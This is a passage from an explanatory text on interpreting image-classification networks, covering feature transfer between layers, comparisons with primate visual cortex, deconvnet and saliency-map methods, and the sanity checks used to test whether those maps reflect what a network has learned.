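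### Specialised features and broken co-adaptation

These tests show that learned features transfer, but they do not measure how specialised each layer is. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured this using the Caffe version of AlexNet.

They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained one network on each group. They then built new networks by copying the first few layers of a trained one, freezing them, and training the remaining layers from new random weights. With three copied layers, the comparison looks like this:

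| Network | Layers 1 to 3 | Layers 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| baseB | trained on B | trained on B at the same time |
| B3B | copied from baseB and frozen | restarted and trained on B |
| A3B | copied from the network trained on A and frozen | restarted and trained on B |

If A3B classifies the B categories as well as baseB, the first three layers are general, at least for these two tasks. If it does worse, those layers may be specialised for A. But accuracy could also fall because the researchers cut the network in two. The layers of baseB were trained together, so layer 4 may depend on peculiarities of layer 3 that a layer 4 retrained from scratch cannot learn to use. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. B3B can serve as a control because co-adaptation affects it too, but its copied layers were trained on B.

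Suppose baseB is right 62% of the time, B4B 58% and A4B 56%. The total loss is 6 points. Four of them also appear in B4B, so they come from breaking up layers that learned together. The other two come from features specialised for A. (These figures are invented, apart from the first, which is close to baseB's real accuracy of 62.5%.)

The researchers repeated this for every cut from layer 1 to layer 7, in both directions, with four random splits of the categories. Training one network took nine and a half days, so there are few runs for each cut. The results were:

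- Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly.
- Accuracy fell slightly after copying three layers and more clearly after copying four to seven.
- For cuts after layers 3, 4 and 5, most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation.
- For cuts after layers 6 and 7, most of it came from specialised features.

Researchers already expected layer 1 to be general, because networks trained on photographs nearly always learn edge and colour filters there. Yosinski and colleagues remark that any other result makes people suspect a software bug. The new findings were that layer 2 also transfers well and that features in the middle layers are co-adapted.

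B4B also shows why a low score is hard to interpret. Its frozen layers are the same ones that baseB uses, so attaching baseB's own upper layers would restore the full accuracy. The frozen layers therefore contain all the necessary information, but the new upper layers did not learn to use it fully.

Random splits make the two tasks similar, since each group gets about half of the cat categories and half of the dog categories. The researchers also tried a harder split, with 551 categories of man-made things in one group and 449 categories of natural things in the other. With seven copied layers, accuracy fell by about 25 points, compared with 8 for the random splits. How general a feature is therefore depends on the tasks being compared.

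Even features from the distant task were better than random filters. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two layers of random filters, and with three or more the network did little better than guessing. Donahue and colleagues had found that features from a network with random weights did about as well as hand-designed ones, though they gave no figures. The two results are hard to compare because Donahue and colleagues fitted only a simple classifier to the random features. Yosinski and colleagues warn that their network with three random layers failed to train properly, and that other settings might work much better.

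Finally, they let the copied layers continue to learn. Networks that started from A and trained fully on B were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained only on B. Longer training does not explain this, because networks that started from B and trained on B for the same extra time did not show the same improvement. The images from A apparently still had an effect after 450,000 further updates.

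Other researchers used the experiment as a reference outside vision. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) checked a different measure of generality against it, using networks that solve equations.

### Comparing layers with visual cortex

Neuroscientists also fitted weighted sums of a layer's activations, but to predict how strongly neurons fire rather than which label an image has. They mainly studied the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that supports object recognition. Signals pass from area V1, where many neurons respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Activity in IT indicates which object is present despite changes in position, size and viewing angle.

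In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues used implanted electrodes to record from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 across two macaque monkeys. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, such as faces, boats and chairs, for a tenth of a second each. The researchers placed each object on a randomly chosen natural background, so the background did not help identify the object.

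Their network, HMO, was a four-layer convolutional network, not AlexNet. They found it by searching for designs that recognise objects well, without using any brain data. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of HMO's activations to the site's responses to some of the images, then used this sum to predict its responses to the others.

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, and no model can predict this noise. The score is therefore the percentage of the repeatable variation that the model predicts. If 80% of the variation at a site is repeatable and the predictions account for 40%, the score is 50%. HMO's top layer scored 48.5% for IT, nearly twice the score of the best earlier model. Its third layer matched V4 best, scoring 51.7%.

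Yamins and colleagues also tested thousands of smaller networks, and those that recognised objects better tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 for networks chosen at random and 0.78 for networks selected for how well they recognised objects.

*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared HMO, Zeiler and Fergus's network, and a version of AlexNet that was first trained on ImageNet's 22,000 categories. The images, again shown to two macaques, were 1,960 pictures of 49 objects on random backgrounds.

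They first tested whether a classifier could recognise objects as well from a network's activations as from recordings in IT. For a fair comparison, they used 80 units from each network and 80 recording sites, and added noise to the activations to match the noise in the recordings. Zeiler and Fergus's network did as well as IT, AlexNet did somewhat worse, and all three networks did better than V4. AlexNet did slightly better than IT when the comparison used 40 single neurons, whose recordings were noisier.

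They then predicted the IT responses, as Yamins and colleagues had done. AlexNet and Zeiler and Fergus's network predicted them better than HMO, but no network explained all of the repeatable variation. Several researchers worked on both papers, and both used the same numbers of recording sites, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared AlexNet with human brain scans and recordings from two monkeys. They compared how similar the responses to each pair of images were in the brain and in the network, which avoided fitting a weight for every unit. Suppose the activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT) differs by 0.3 between a cat and a dog, 0.6 between a dog and a chair, and 0.7 between a cat and a chair. If the differences between a layer's activations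 put the three pairs in the same order, the layer agrees perfectly with IT, even if the numbers differ. The study used 96 images, which form 4,560 pairs, and measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| AlexNet layer | Human early visual cortex | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
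| 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would reach only about 0.26 to 0.48 for human IT. AlexNet's layer 7 came close to this range, while a combination of 27 older models reached 0.17. For monkey IT, the combination reached 0.25, and AlexNet's lead over it could be due to chance.

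AlexNet differed from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) mainly in grouping images less strongly by category. In IT, human and animal faces form one cluster, and living things are clearly separate from objects. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained classifiers to detect animals, faces and bodies from layer 7's responses to 884 other images. They then combined these classifiers with AlexNet's layers, weighting each to fit the human scans. Agreement on images left out of the fitting rose to 0.38, which is within the range expected of a perfect model.

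They suggest that a model of IT may need training on large sets of labelled images. Their comparison cannot show this, because AlexNet was also deeper than the other models and was trained on far more images in total.

### Good prediction and shared mechanisms

A network can predict neurons' responses well without working as the neurons do. Suppose a unit in the network responds to fur and a neuron responds to the shape of an animal. Fur and animal shapes usually occur together in ordinary photographs, so the unit's response predicts the neuron's. Only unusual images, such as a picture of a fur-covered chair, would reveal the difference.

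The fitted weights also make it harder to tell whether individual units resemble neurons. If we replace two activations, a and b, with their sum and difference, weighted sums can still recover a and b exactly. The network's last layer can therefore produce the same scores, and a predictor can fit the neurons equally well. But the new units respond to different things from the old ones, and we can't tell from recognition accuracy or the fit to the brain which pair is more like the neurons. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* addresses a related problem with models trained only to categorise objects.

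Cadieu and colleagues found that recordings from V4 predicted IT activity about as well as the networks did. But the IT sites that V4 predicted well were often not those that Zeiler and Fergus's network predicted well. The correlation across sites was 0.48 between V4's scores and that network's, compared with 0.96 between AlexNet's and that network's. V4 and the networks may therefore explain different parts of IT's activity. Cadieu and colleagues write that it is "yet to be determined" whether the networks and the brain use similar mechanisms.

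Several findings make a superficial match less likely. The backgrounds were random, so the match can't come from scenery that usually appears with an object. Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical model that knows every object's category and nothing else. It predicted IT much less well than HMO did and explained almost nothing in V4, so the match involves more than object categories. The layers also follow the order of the visual areas, with early visual cortex most similar to AlexNet's layer 2 and IT most similar to layers 6 and 7.

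Later studies confirmed this order with other networks. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) found a similar progression in human brain recordings with an eight-layer network. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023), early layers predicted V4 better and later layers predicted IT better. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) found that V4 matched a later layer than V1 did in most trained networks, but that both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network with the same design. The order therefore depends on what a network has learned as well as on how its layers are arranged.

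These results don't identify the mechanism. The 2014 studies used pictures of recognisable objects. *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels, 2018) points out that a realistic model should also reproduce how IT neurons respond to abstract shapes, which neuroscientists had studied for decades.

Researchers now also compare networks that learned different tasks. The network in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* learned to predict upcoming visual input instead of naming objects. Of the models compared, it best captured the responses of neurons along the pathway that processes motion. This shows that a network can match visual cortex well without training on object labels. The finding is compatible with the results for IT, which belongs to a different pathway. As of 2026, researchers still don't know how far the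 networks and the brain share a mechanism.

### Information that a network contains but may not use

The same uncertainty applies to the network itself. In the kitchen and beach example, suppose the next layer gives unit 2 a weight of zero. The predictor still needs unit 2 to separate the two kinds of scene, but the network's output doesn't depend on it.

Donahue and colleagues found that indoor and outdoor pictures form separate clusters in layer 6 of DeCAF, although the training labels don't include "indoor" or "outdoor". The network might use this difference to recognise a gondola or a stove, or the difference might be a by-product of features that serve some other purpose. A classifier that separates the two clusters would be equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the difference.

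Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's results also show that information is available in AlexNet, but not how much the network's own labels depend on it. A classifier on layer 7 could tell living from non-living things with 96% accuracy, yet this division was much weaker in the layer as a whole than in IT, and the researchers had to amplify it to match the brain. Finding out how much AlexNet's labels depend on the division requires changing the activations, or the pixels that produce them, and measuring how the output changes.

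## Tracing a network's response back to the pixels

A classifier fitted to AlexNet's activations can show what information a layer contains, but not which parts of a photograph produced it. To find out, Zeiler and Fergus ran a network in reverse from a single activation, and covered up parts of photographs to see how the output changed. Simonyan and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel influences a category's score. The resulting images often looked convincing, and researchers only later tested how much they depend on what the network has learned.

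### The deconvnet

A program first runs a photograph through the network and records which position in each max-pooling window held the largest number. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The program then picks one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and works back towards the image in three steps:

1. Unpool: put each number back at the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
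2. Rectify: replace negative numbers with zero.
3. Filter: multiply each number by the weights of the filter that produced it, and add the results to the patch that the filter had covered. (This is a convolution with the transposed filter.)

It repeats these steps for each layer below, leaving out unpooling where there was no pooling, until it reaches the pixels.

The small image in the first section showed a bright band on a dark background. Its feature map had 18 in every row of the left column, and max pooling kept only one of them. Suppose the switch recorded the position of the top one.

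```
kept     unpooled     rectified    projected to pixels

18       18  0  0     18  0  0     -18  18   0   0
          0  0  0      0  0  0     -18  18   0   0
          0  0  0      0  0  0       0   0   0   0
                                     0   0   0   0
```

The result is dark on the left and bright on the right, like the edge that activated the unit. The right-hand edge of the band is missing because it did not contribute to this activation.

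The rectifying step is the least obvious of the three. ReLU never outputs a negative number, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed activations to be non-negative too. They also tried blocking the signal wherever the original ReLU had output zero, but decided against it partly because the pictures were much less clear.

### What the pictures showed in layers 2 to 5

Zeiler and Fergus chose feature maps at random from their improved version of AlexNet. For each map, they found the nine strongest activations across the validation images, projected each one back to pixels, and printed the results next to the original patches.

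| Layer | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|
| 2 | corners, and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | textures such as mesh, and printed text |
| 4 | parts typical of a category, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

In one layer 5 map, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed grass in the background of each, which suggests that the unit responded to the grass rather than the objects in front of it. Zeiler and Fergus also followed some maps through training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, but the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

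These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of the pictures, and the researchers did not count how many maps fit them. The descriptions do agree with the transfer experiments, in which later layers were more specialised.

### A redesign based on the pictures

Zeiler and Fergus also inspected the first two layers of the original design and found two problems. Most first-layer filters responded to very fine or very broad patterns, and few responded to those in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a system samples an image too coarsely.

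AlexNet applies its first filters only at every fourth pixel, a stride of 4. Suppose an image has stripes that repeat every five pixels, starting at pixel 0. The network applies a filter at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which lie 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 pixels past the start of a stripe. The activations change slowly from one position to the next, as they would for broad stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Later layers cannot use this filter's output to distinguish the two patterns. With a stride of 2, the positions are close enough to capture the real stripes.

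Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. After retraining, the second-layer pictures no longer showed aliasing, and a single network's top-5 error on the validation images was 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet.

This supports the diagnosis but does not show that removing the aliasing caused the whole gain. The new network also used a stride of 2 in the second layer and full connections in layers that AlexNet had divided between two graphics cards. Its first layer performs about 60% more multiplications than AlexNet's, because it applies its smaller filters at four times as many positions. Zeiler and Fergus do not report a separate score for each change. They also lowered the error to 16.0% by adding more filters to layers 3, 4 and 5, a change they do not attribute to any picture.

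The deconvnet itself contributed even less. It was needed to find the aliasing in layer 2, but not the gap in the middle frequencies, because anyone can print first-layer filters directly, as Krizhevsky and colleagues had done. The pictures gave the researchers a good reason to try a smaller stride, but someone trying different strides could have found the same improvement.

### Covering parts of the image

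The gondola example left open whether a network responds to the boat or to the water around it. Zeiler and Fergus tested for this kind of difference by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct category at each position. If the probability falls when the square covers the boat but not when it covers the water, the label depends on the boat.

They show the results for three photographs, including one of a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's most probable label was "tennis ball".

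In the second photograph, of a car, the strongest layer 5 map responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", depended mostly on the wheel. In the third, of an Afghan hound and people, the strongest map responded to faces, while the label depended on the dog. The most active feature map therefore does not reliably show what determines the label.

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network responds to local structure, not just the broad scene. Their test directly changes the pixels and measures the effect, but three photographs are too few to show how often this is true across 1,000 categories. The network also rarely saw grey squares in training, so some of the drop could come from the square itself rather than from what it hides.

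In another masking experiment, reported in the 2013 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs. They recorded which activations rose and which fell, and scored how much this pattern differed between photographs. In layer 5 the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for patches covered at random. Hiding an eye thus had a similar effect in different dogs, although nobody had labelled any eyes. In layer 7 all four scores were between 0.068 and 0.073. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds. The finding is tentative because the experiment used only five dogs.

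### Saliency maps

Covering every part of an image means running the network many times. Simonyan and colleagues needed only one forward and one backward pass. They began with a linear classifier, where the score of category c for an image I is

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Here the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A convolutional network is not linear, but close to a particular photograph I₀ a linear function can approximate it. The first-order Taylor expansion gives

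S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Collecting the constant terms into b = S_c(I₀) − w · I₀ turns this back into w · I + b. Each weight in w is now the slope of the score with respect to one colour value. Backpropagation computes these slopes as it does in training, except that it continues to the pixels and leaves the network's own weights unchanged.

The saliency map takes the largest slope at each pixel, ignoring its sign. If the slopes for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the pixel's value is 0.5. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore alter the score a lot, in either direction.

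A slope describes only small changes. If a score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays level, the slope at a brightness of 2 is zero. The map is black there, even though darkening the pixel to 0 would lower the score. Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with this by averaging the slopes along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 localisation task. For each of the network's five guesses, they treated the brightest 5% of the saliency map as object and the darkest 30% as background. A standard program then used colour to assign the remaining pixels to object or background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. Their error was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but the winning system had learned from images with boxes already marked, while theirs had learned only from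 labels.

So a network trained only to name objects also contains information about where they are. Reusing a box from another image of the same category would succeed only about 21% of the time, even with the right label. The result improves on the team's 50.0% in 2012, but probably because the network labelled more images correctly rather than because it drew better boxes. It mislabelled 17.7% of the validation images. If it did about as well on the test images, it drew an acceptable box for roughly 65% of those it labelled correctly, compared with 68% for the 2012 system.

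### The difference at the ReLU

The two methods look unrelated, but Simonyan and colleagues showed that they are nearly the same calculation. Backpropagation through a convolution also applies the transposed filter. Through max pooling, it sends the signal to the position that held the maximum, which is what the switches do. (The deconvnet also ignores AlexNet's normalisation step, which makes little difference.)

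They differ at the ReLU. The gradient passes a signal back only where the ReLU's original input was positive. The deconvnet ignores that input and passes the signal only where the signal itself is positive. A third method, guided backpropagation, requires both to be positive. In an example with three units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
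| Signal from the layer above | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Passed back by the gradient | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Passed back by the deconvnet | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Passed back by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Unit 2 was off, so a small change in its input would have no effect and its gradient is zero. The deconvnet passes back 2 anyway. Unit 1 was on and lowered the chosen activation, so its gradient is −1. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both leave out this negative value, so neither computes the true gradient.

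Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation because the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures from the higher layers of a network they had built without max pooling. The network was about as accurate as AlexNet, but it had no switches. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) explains that the deconvnet gets almost all its information about a particular photograph from the switches. Guided backpropagation can use the pattern of active ReLUs instead. It gave sharper pictures than the deconvnet even in a network trained with max pooling, but Springenberg and colleagues judged this by eye and did not measure whether the pictures explained the output better.

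Class activation maps and their successor, Grad-CAM, trace a category's score back to the last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels. A class activation map adds up that layer's feature maps, weighting each by its contribution to the score, but it works only for networks with a particular kind of final layer. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by weighting each feature map by the average slope of the score with respect to that map. It then sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The result is coarse because the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, for example, has only 13 × 13 positions. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation picture.

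### Changing the chosen unit

If a deconvnet picture shows what activates a particular unit, choosing another unit should give a different picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested this on AlexNet. They kept the switches and other records from one photograph but varied the activation at the start of the backward pass, using the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures hardly changed, especially when the backward pass started from the last layers.

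The photograph therefore determines most of the picture, through the switches. To measure how much information the records contain, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a layer's output and these records. Using the switches gave a 36% lower error than using the record of which ReLUs were active, and using both lowered it by another 15%.

This weakens Zeiler and Fergus's findings but doesn't refute them. They chose the nine photographs that activated a unit most, and that choice does depend on the unit. If all nine show dogs' faces, that is evidence about the unit even without a deconvnet. The claim about the layer 5 unit that seemed to respond to grass is harder to support, because the patches had little else in common and the claim rests on the projections. Covering the grass and checking whether the activation falls would test it directly. Zeiler and Fergus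 ran this kind of test on their three occlusion photographs, and the activation fell when the square covered the pattern in the projection.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used the pictures to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. A standard program turned each picture into an outline, and they measured its overlap with an outline drawn by a person. Overlap is the area the two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. As a baseline, they gave the program the same blurred spot for every photograph.

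| Starting point, using AlexNet | Overlap | Pixels assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 82.8% |
| Same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation | 55.6% | 82.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 75.9% |
| Blurred spot | 46.3% | 79.0% |

The gradient clearly did better than the spot, so it does locate objects. The deconvnet was slightly better by one measure and worse by the other. The guided rule produced sharper pictures than the gradient, but they gave no advantage.

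### Why the pictures look like the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation can produce a clear picture from an untrained network. They proved that when a small convolutional network has random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image.

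A patch with two pixels, (1, 0), shows why. The forward ReLU keeps only the filters whose first weight is positive, because only those respond positively to the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with positive multipliers. Their first weights accumulate, while their second weights are negative as often as positive and cancel out, so the sum is proportional to the patch itself. With the ordinary gradient, the multipliers can also be negative, so the first weights cancel too and the result is noise.

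The deconvnet ignores the forward ReLU, so without max pooling it also gives noise in a random network. With max pooling, the switches mostly point to filters that responded to the patch, and the deconvnet recovers the image in much the same way. This recovery requires small filters. In one experiment, a convolutional network with 64 random filters recovered the image better than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden neurons.

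Training does change the pictures that guided backpropagation produces. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, one layer at a time and left the later layers random. With more trained convolutional layers, the method removed more of the background. Training the fully connected layers made almost no further difference, although these layers combine the features into category scores. The pictures therefore reflect which patches pass through the convolutional layers, but give little information about why the network prefers one category to another.

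To measure this, Nie and colleagues used each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compute pictures for two randomly chosen categories, then measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, in both the trained and the random network.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, however, had found that gradient maps also emphasise the same object whichever category they start from. The two results are compatible if the pixels of a gradient map change while the bright region stays in roughly the same place. A large distance between two noisy maps does not prove that they highlight different objects.

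### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned such comparisons into a general test. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down to the first layer. At each stage they compared the new map with the original.

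The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, even when no learned weights remained. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. An edge detector's output can look like a good explanation because people expect an explanation for a picture of a bird to highlight the bird's outline.

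The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird remained visible after several stages, and the maps stayed similar when the comparison ignored signs. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once. For example, the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, 1) are identical without their signs, but they rank the three pixels in opposite orders. Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes by pixel values, so the object's shape remains visible even when the slopes are random.

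In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained smaller networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks had learned no real relation between images and labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, so a viewer could mistake them for a real explanation.

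### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the result depends on the images. Most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre. A good map for a trained network highlights that object, but a map for a network with random weights may highlight it too, because the object contains most of the image's edges. The two maps can then be similar even if the method does depend on the weights.

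They therefore built tasks in which the right answer was known. In one, each image combined photographs of two objects, one from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always named the object from the first group. They trained an 18-layer network on these pairs until it was right about 77% of the time. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso. For a network with random weights, and for one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs, both methods highlighted both objects.

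Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned. This is consistent with the findings of Nie and colleagues, who changed the category but kept the same network. Training on the pairs may have taught the convolutional layers to ignore baboons, in which case guided backpropagation would leave the baboon out. Yona and Greenfeld show a few examples and no measurements, so it is unclear how general the result is.

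*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) made two further objections. The first is that a useless method can pass. If a method returned random noise for every image, its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common, which would earn it the best possible score. The paper proved this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good score may come from noise.

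The second objection is that randomising the layers from the top down should leave parts of a correct map unchanged. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights, so a correct map is dark there before and after randomisation. This reasoning applies as long as the early layers keep their trained weights, so it explains similarity in the early stages of the test better than similarity after all the weights are random.

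Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by covering patches with a blurred copy of the image, in the order each map ranked them, and recording how fast the category's probability fell. Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result, probably because the tests measure different things. When a photograph shows one main object, covering its edges lowers the right category's probability, so a map that marks the object does well even if it would be the same for any other category. Such a map can help find the object, but not explain why the network labelled it "Pomeranian" rather than "Pekinese".

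The objections limit the uses of the randomisation test. A map can pass and still be wrong, and small differences in score are a poor basis for ranking methods. But if the map for an image stays the same after every weight has changed, that map cannot show what training added. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that, of the methods tested, all those that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to the weights. This agrees with the main division that Adebayo and colleagues found.

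### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but with more caution about how they measure similarity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the test and allows any suitable similarity measure. The choice of measure can decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing changed. Yet the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

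This happens because smooth maps without negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity. The maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) score 0.98, even though their bright and dark patches are swapped. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which tests a convolutional network and a transformer, leaves out SSIM and cites Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also cites their objections and treats the test only as a complementary check.

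Summaries of the results need checking too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the methods that have passed and cites Adebayo and colleagues for the deconvnet's failure, but Adebayo and colleagues do not describe testing the deconvnet. The better evidence against it comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi and from Nie and colleagues.

Medical researchers have also used the test. *LAYER* (2025), a study of back pain, found that average saliency fell when its network had random weights, and concluded that its explanations depend on what the network learned. A fall in the average is weak evidence for this, because every value could shrink by the same factor without changing the ranking of the tissues.

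Larger networks have not made the maps reliably better. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks with 7 to 303 million parameters on photographs of pets and two collections of chest X-rays. They applied five methods, including gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, and measured how well each map matched the region people marked as the animal or the signs of disease. In most comparisons, deeper and larger networks scored no higher than smaller ones. Pre-training usually improved accuracy and made the maps depend more on the weights, but it did not consistently improve how well they matched the marked regions.

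Some networks predicted well even though their maps barely overlapped the marked region. Either the network relied on something outside the region, such as a marking on the X-ray film, or the map missed what the network used. The overlap score can't distinguish between these explanations, but covering the marked region and running the network again, as Zeiler and Fergus did with the Pomeranian's face, would help.

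## Generating images that excite a unit or a class

Deconvnet pictures and saliency maps start from a photograph, so they depend partly on which photograph a researcher chooses. Activation maximisation can start from random noise or a blank image. A program adjusts the image step by step until a chosen unit's activation or a chosen category's score becomes large, and the researcher examines the result for signs of what the unit or category responds to. The first pictures were hard to make out. Researchers made them clearer by adding constraints, but every constraint also adds something to the picture that did not come from the network.

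### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training changes the weights, while activation maximisation keeps them fixed and changes the image. As for a saliency map, backpropagation gives the slope of the chosen activation a with respect to every colour value in the image x. The program then takes a small step uphill:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. It repeats this until the activation stops rising, a procedure known as gradient ascent.

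Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They also saw that it needs a limit, because a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels. Doubling the contrast of the image doubles the sum, so the sum could grow forever. They therefore rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. (The norm, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.) With this limit, the image that most excites a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of the unit's filter.

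Erhan and colleagues tried the method on three-layer networks trained without labels, using handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 × 12. For each unit they started from nine random images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer patterns looked like distorted digits, and others looked like corners. But with patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starts led to different patterns. They suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were simple. AlexNet's input has about 125 times as many pixels as the 20 × 20 patches.

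### Class images from an ImageNet network

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to their ImageNet network in 2013. They could maximise a category's own score, whereas Le and colleagues had needed labelled test images to find their cat unit. Instead of fixing the norm, they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the score of category c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They started from an image of zeros, which stands for the average training image because the network receives images with that average subtracted. At the end they added the average back.

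The linear classifier that introduced saliency maps, S_c(I) = w · I + b, also shows what the penalty does. At the best image the slope of the whole expression is zero, so w − 2λI = 0 and

I = w / (2λ)

Suppose an image has two pixels, with weights 3 and −1. With λ = 0.5 the best image is (3, −1), and with λ = 0.25 it is (6, −2). The penalty determines the image's contrast but not its pattern. Without the penalty there would be no best image, because more contrast would always raise the score.

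In a convolutional network, the gradient of the score with respect to the image takes the place of w, and it changes as the image changes. The penalty can then affect the pattern too, and the search may stop at a local peak. Shuffling an image's pixels leaves its norm unchanged, so the penalty is the same for an image that looks like a photograph and a shuffled copy that looks like noise.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score because a program can raise a softmax probability by lowering the other scores. In the earlier softmax example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the first score to −2 raises the second category's probability from 0.24 to 0.71, while its own score stays at 1. An image made this way would show what counts against the first category. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, and the pictures were less clear. *Feature Visualization* (Olah,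 Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports the same result but adds that softmax may simply be harder to optimise.

### Blur, clipping and a search by eye

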